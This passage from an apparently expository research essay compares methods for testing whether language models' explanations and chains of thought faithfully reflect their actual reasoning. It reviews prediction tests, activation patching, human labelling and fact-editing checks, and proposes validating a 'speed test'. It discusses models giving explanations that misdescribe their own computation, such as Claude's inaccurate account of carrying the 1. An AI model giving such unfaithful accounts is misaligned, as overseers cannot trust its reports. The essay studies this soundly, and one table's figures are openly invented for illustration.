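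*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) objects that cuts, edits and hints each expose only a particular kind of shortcut, and that researchers have to design new ones for each setting. The speed test has the same drawback, since every kind of problem needs its own decoy.

### Predicting other answers

The prediction test by Mayne and colleagues leaves the model's reasoning intact. They drew their questions from seven real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. For example, after a model explained its verdict on one patient, five other models predicted the first model's verdict on another patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age. They made this prediction first without the explanation and then with it.

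Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. The measured gains in accuracy were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points over 7,000 pairs of questions.

This test can reveal a general tendency that an explanation leaves out, because the tendency will affect the model's answers to related questions. In a speed test, by contrast, a tendency present in every copy of the run cancels out. This test can also show which factors a model explains badly. When two people in the income questions differed in education, the explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five predictors as when they had the same education. Differences in sex or race had no such effect.

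But predictions can't distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. An observer who thinks a model factors quadratics will predict the same solutions as one who thinks it completes the square, and both will be right whichever method the model uses. The speed test may distinguish the two descriptions, since only one fits the half-finished work.

### Tracing an answer and its explanation to the same activations

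Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared the internal causes of an answer with those of its explanation. Their method, activation patching, requires three kinds of run. Suppose a model has to confirm that "he drank a cup of sand" makes no sense. The clean run uses this sentence. The corrupted run replaces "sand" with "tea", which changes the right answer. In each patched run, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but copy in one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is

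effect = p(original output, patched run) − p(original output, corrupted run)

A large effect means the activation carries information the model used to produce the original output. The researchers repeat this for each token from the replaced word onwards and for every layer, which gives a table of effects for the answer. They make a second table for the explanation, averaging over its tokens. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it is high when the effects have the same pattern.

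Six versions of Google's Gemma 2 were tested on three sets of 100 questions. On questions about sentences that defy common sense, the smallest model scored −0.06 before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.44 afterward. The largest scored 0.39 before and 0.51 afterward.

The method works even when the answer is a single token, which a speed test can't time. It could also show that a model based its answer on one part of the question and its explanation on another. But it takes a lot of compute, since a question with 40 relevant tokens in a model with 30 layers needs 1,200 patched runs for each output.

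A high score also doesn't show that the explanation is true. When Claude described carrying the 1, both the sum and the description presumably depended on the digits of 36 and 59, so the two tables could be similar even though the description was wrong. The speed test compares the content of descriptions, which can come from any source.

### When tests disagree

Different tests often produce conflicting results for the same explanations. Yeo and colleagues also used CC-SHAP, an older measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. On the common-sense questions, the smallest Gemma model scored 0.82 with CC-SHAP and −0.06 with activation patching. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures gave opposite results for 48% of explanations on one set of questions, averaged over four models. Two unrelated measures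 that each passed half of the explanations would give opposite results about 50% of the time.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on one faithfulness measure and then evaluating it on the others. Sun warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to another. Training a model to do well on one measure also doesn't show which measure is right. To find that out, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

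### Why people can't supply the right answers

One way to test faithfulness is to have people label the explanations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs annotators to read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, then judge whether the text reflects the model's internal reasoning. Annotators can't see that reasoning, and the gaps and contradictions they can spot in the text aren't reliable signs of what the model did.

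*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured how well people make a simpler judgement of this kind. The researchers took the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school math problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it. Participants then had to pick which one of four sentences had influenced the later one.

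The 80 participants all had degrees and could earn bonuses for good scores. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or familiarity with AI. Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right about 40% of the time.

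One question concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the earlier one that stated the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to plan its approach instead.

This example also shows a weakness of the study. Deleting a filler sentence can change what a model writes next without changing how it solves the problem, so participants may have looked for sentences that affected the solution, while the researchers measured effects on the next sentence. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen's (21%), so the difficulty may also depend on the model. Still, they couldn't tell from the text which sentences affected the next one. There is little reason to expect people to be better at identifying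 a whole method, particularly one that the model carries out in its activations.

Human labels can also cause simpler problems. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that one benchmark's documentation did not match its data on what the four label codes meant, so the researchers had to work out the right meanings from the data before they could test anything.

### Editing a model so that the faithful explanation is known

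Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed facts stored in a model so that they would know which explanations were faithful. They edited one version of the model to treat the singer Rihanna as a lawyer and another to treat her as a researcher. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is therefore faithful only to the first version.

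Causal Diagnosticity evaluates a faithfulness test by using it to score a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for the same edited model. The test gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its diagnosticity is its average score over all pairs of explanations, so a test that scored explanations at random would get 0.5.

Their four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. In the counting task, a model might have to count how many of an apple, a dog and a grape are fruit. The answer is 2 both for an ordinary model and for one that classifies an apple as an animal and a dog as a fruit.

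The table gives the results for three tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer to the same question. The other tests use the explanation as the model's chain of thought. The tests adapted from Lanham and colleagues measure how much the model's confidence changes after each alteration.

| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Several facts |
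|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Cut short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Add a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Replacing the explanation with dots worked best overall, and it was the only test that reliably beat chance on questions needing several facts. Paraphrasing often did worse than chance. Simulatability failed everywhere, probably because both explanations lead to the same answer and so help the smaller model equally. This doesn't count against Mayne and colleagues' version, which uses related questions. A follow-up question about whether Rihanna is a lawyer would distinguish the two explanations.

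The analogy task shows why researchers must also check the edits. CC-SHAP scored 0.32 on it with Qwen and 0.94 with Gemma. But the edited model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the cases, which suggests that the edits hadn't worked. Zaman and Srivastava consider the results for this task unreliable.

The main experiments made the edits by stating the false fact in the prompt. A test could therefore give a higher score to "Rihanna is a lawyer" just because it matches the prompt, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Editing Qwen's parameters instead gave similar results on most tasks, but worked much less well for checking facts.

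Small choices in how a test was run also had large effects on its score. With Qwen on the fact-checking task, the test that replaces the explanation with dots scored 0.83 when it measured the change in confidence, but 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. The speed test should likewise use the number of steps saved, since recording only "faster" or "slower" discards most of the information.

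A second check gave worse results. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps a model must have carried out, and used them to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most tests scored close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best test for whole chains scored 0.70 and the best for single steps scored 0.59. Neither worked well in the other's setting.

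### The same check for the speed test

Checking the speed test requires runs in which the model's method is known, and training can provide them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small language models trained on arithmetic problems with one written intermediate step. When the steps in the training data contained few errors, the models used their written step to get the answer. Above a critical error rate, they answered without using it, and altering the step hardly changed their answers. The researchers could therefore choose a model's method by setting the error rate.

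For the quadratic, the researcher could teach one model three methods and tie the choice to an arbitrary cue. The model could factor when the unknown is x, complete the square when it is y, and use the quadratic formula when it is z. All three descriptions would then be familiar to the model, and the researcher would know which one was true of each run. Training more copies with the letters switched would rule out an effect of the letters themselves. This design would be better than training one model only to factor and another only to complete the square, because each of those models would be more familiar with its own method and might be unable to use the other, which would make the speed test look better than it is.

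The researcher should confirm that the training worked by changing an intermediate result and checking whether the model's answers change to match. When a model completes the square for y² − 11y − 60 = 0, it reaches (y − 5.5)² = 90.25. If the researcher changes 90.25 to 72.25, its answers should change from −4 and 15 to −3 and 14. A model that was really factoring would probably still answer −4 and 15.

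The researcher then pauses each run partway through and compares the effect of a candidate text with that of a decoy. The two texts are matched for length and for how much help they give, and neither includes any results. The candidate passes the speed test if it saves at least a set number of steps more than the decoy. The researcher should choose this number using one group of problems and measure the error rates on another.

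Having three methods matters because, in real use, the candidate and the decoy may both be false. When the model is factoring, the researcher should also compare completing the square with the quadratic formula and measure how often the test accepts either. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Decoy | Accepted, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Another method | 130 |
| Another method | A third method | 24 |
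| Another method | True explanation | 6 |

The test misses 35% of true explanations. It wrongly accepts 12% of false ones when the decoy is also false, but only 3% when the decoy is the true explanation. By Bayes' rule, if one in ten explanations is true, an accepted explanation has about a 38% chance of being true at the 12% error rate and about a 71% chance at the 3% rate. A researcher who used the true explanation as the decoy for every false candidate would therefore make the test look much more reliable than it would be in practice.

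The researcher should report both error rates separately for early and late pauses, along with the share of copies that never reach the reference result. They should also include runs in which the test ought to find nothing, such as those where the model has memorised the answer or the explanation covers only work the model has already finished. If the test often accepts explanations when the model has memorised the answer, it is detecting something other than the method.

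The researcher could run the dots test on the same pairs. This takes far less compute than resuming hundreds of copies, because it only measures the model's confidence with the explanation and with dots in its place. If the dots test picks out the true explanation as often as the speed test does, the speed test adds little for written reasoning. The researcher could then repeat the comparison on a looped model that uses the same methods without writing them down.

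Good results on quadratics wouldn't show that the test works on other tasks. Sun criticizes existing checks for a similar reason: their labels depend on particular tasks and on how those labels are constructed. The researcher should therefore repeat the check on tasks with quite different methods, such as finding a route through a network from either end. Including ordinary models, not trained for the purpose, would also help, on problems where altering an intermediate result has already shown which method the model uses.
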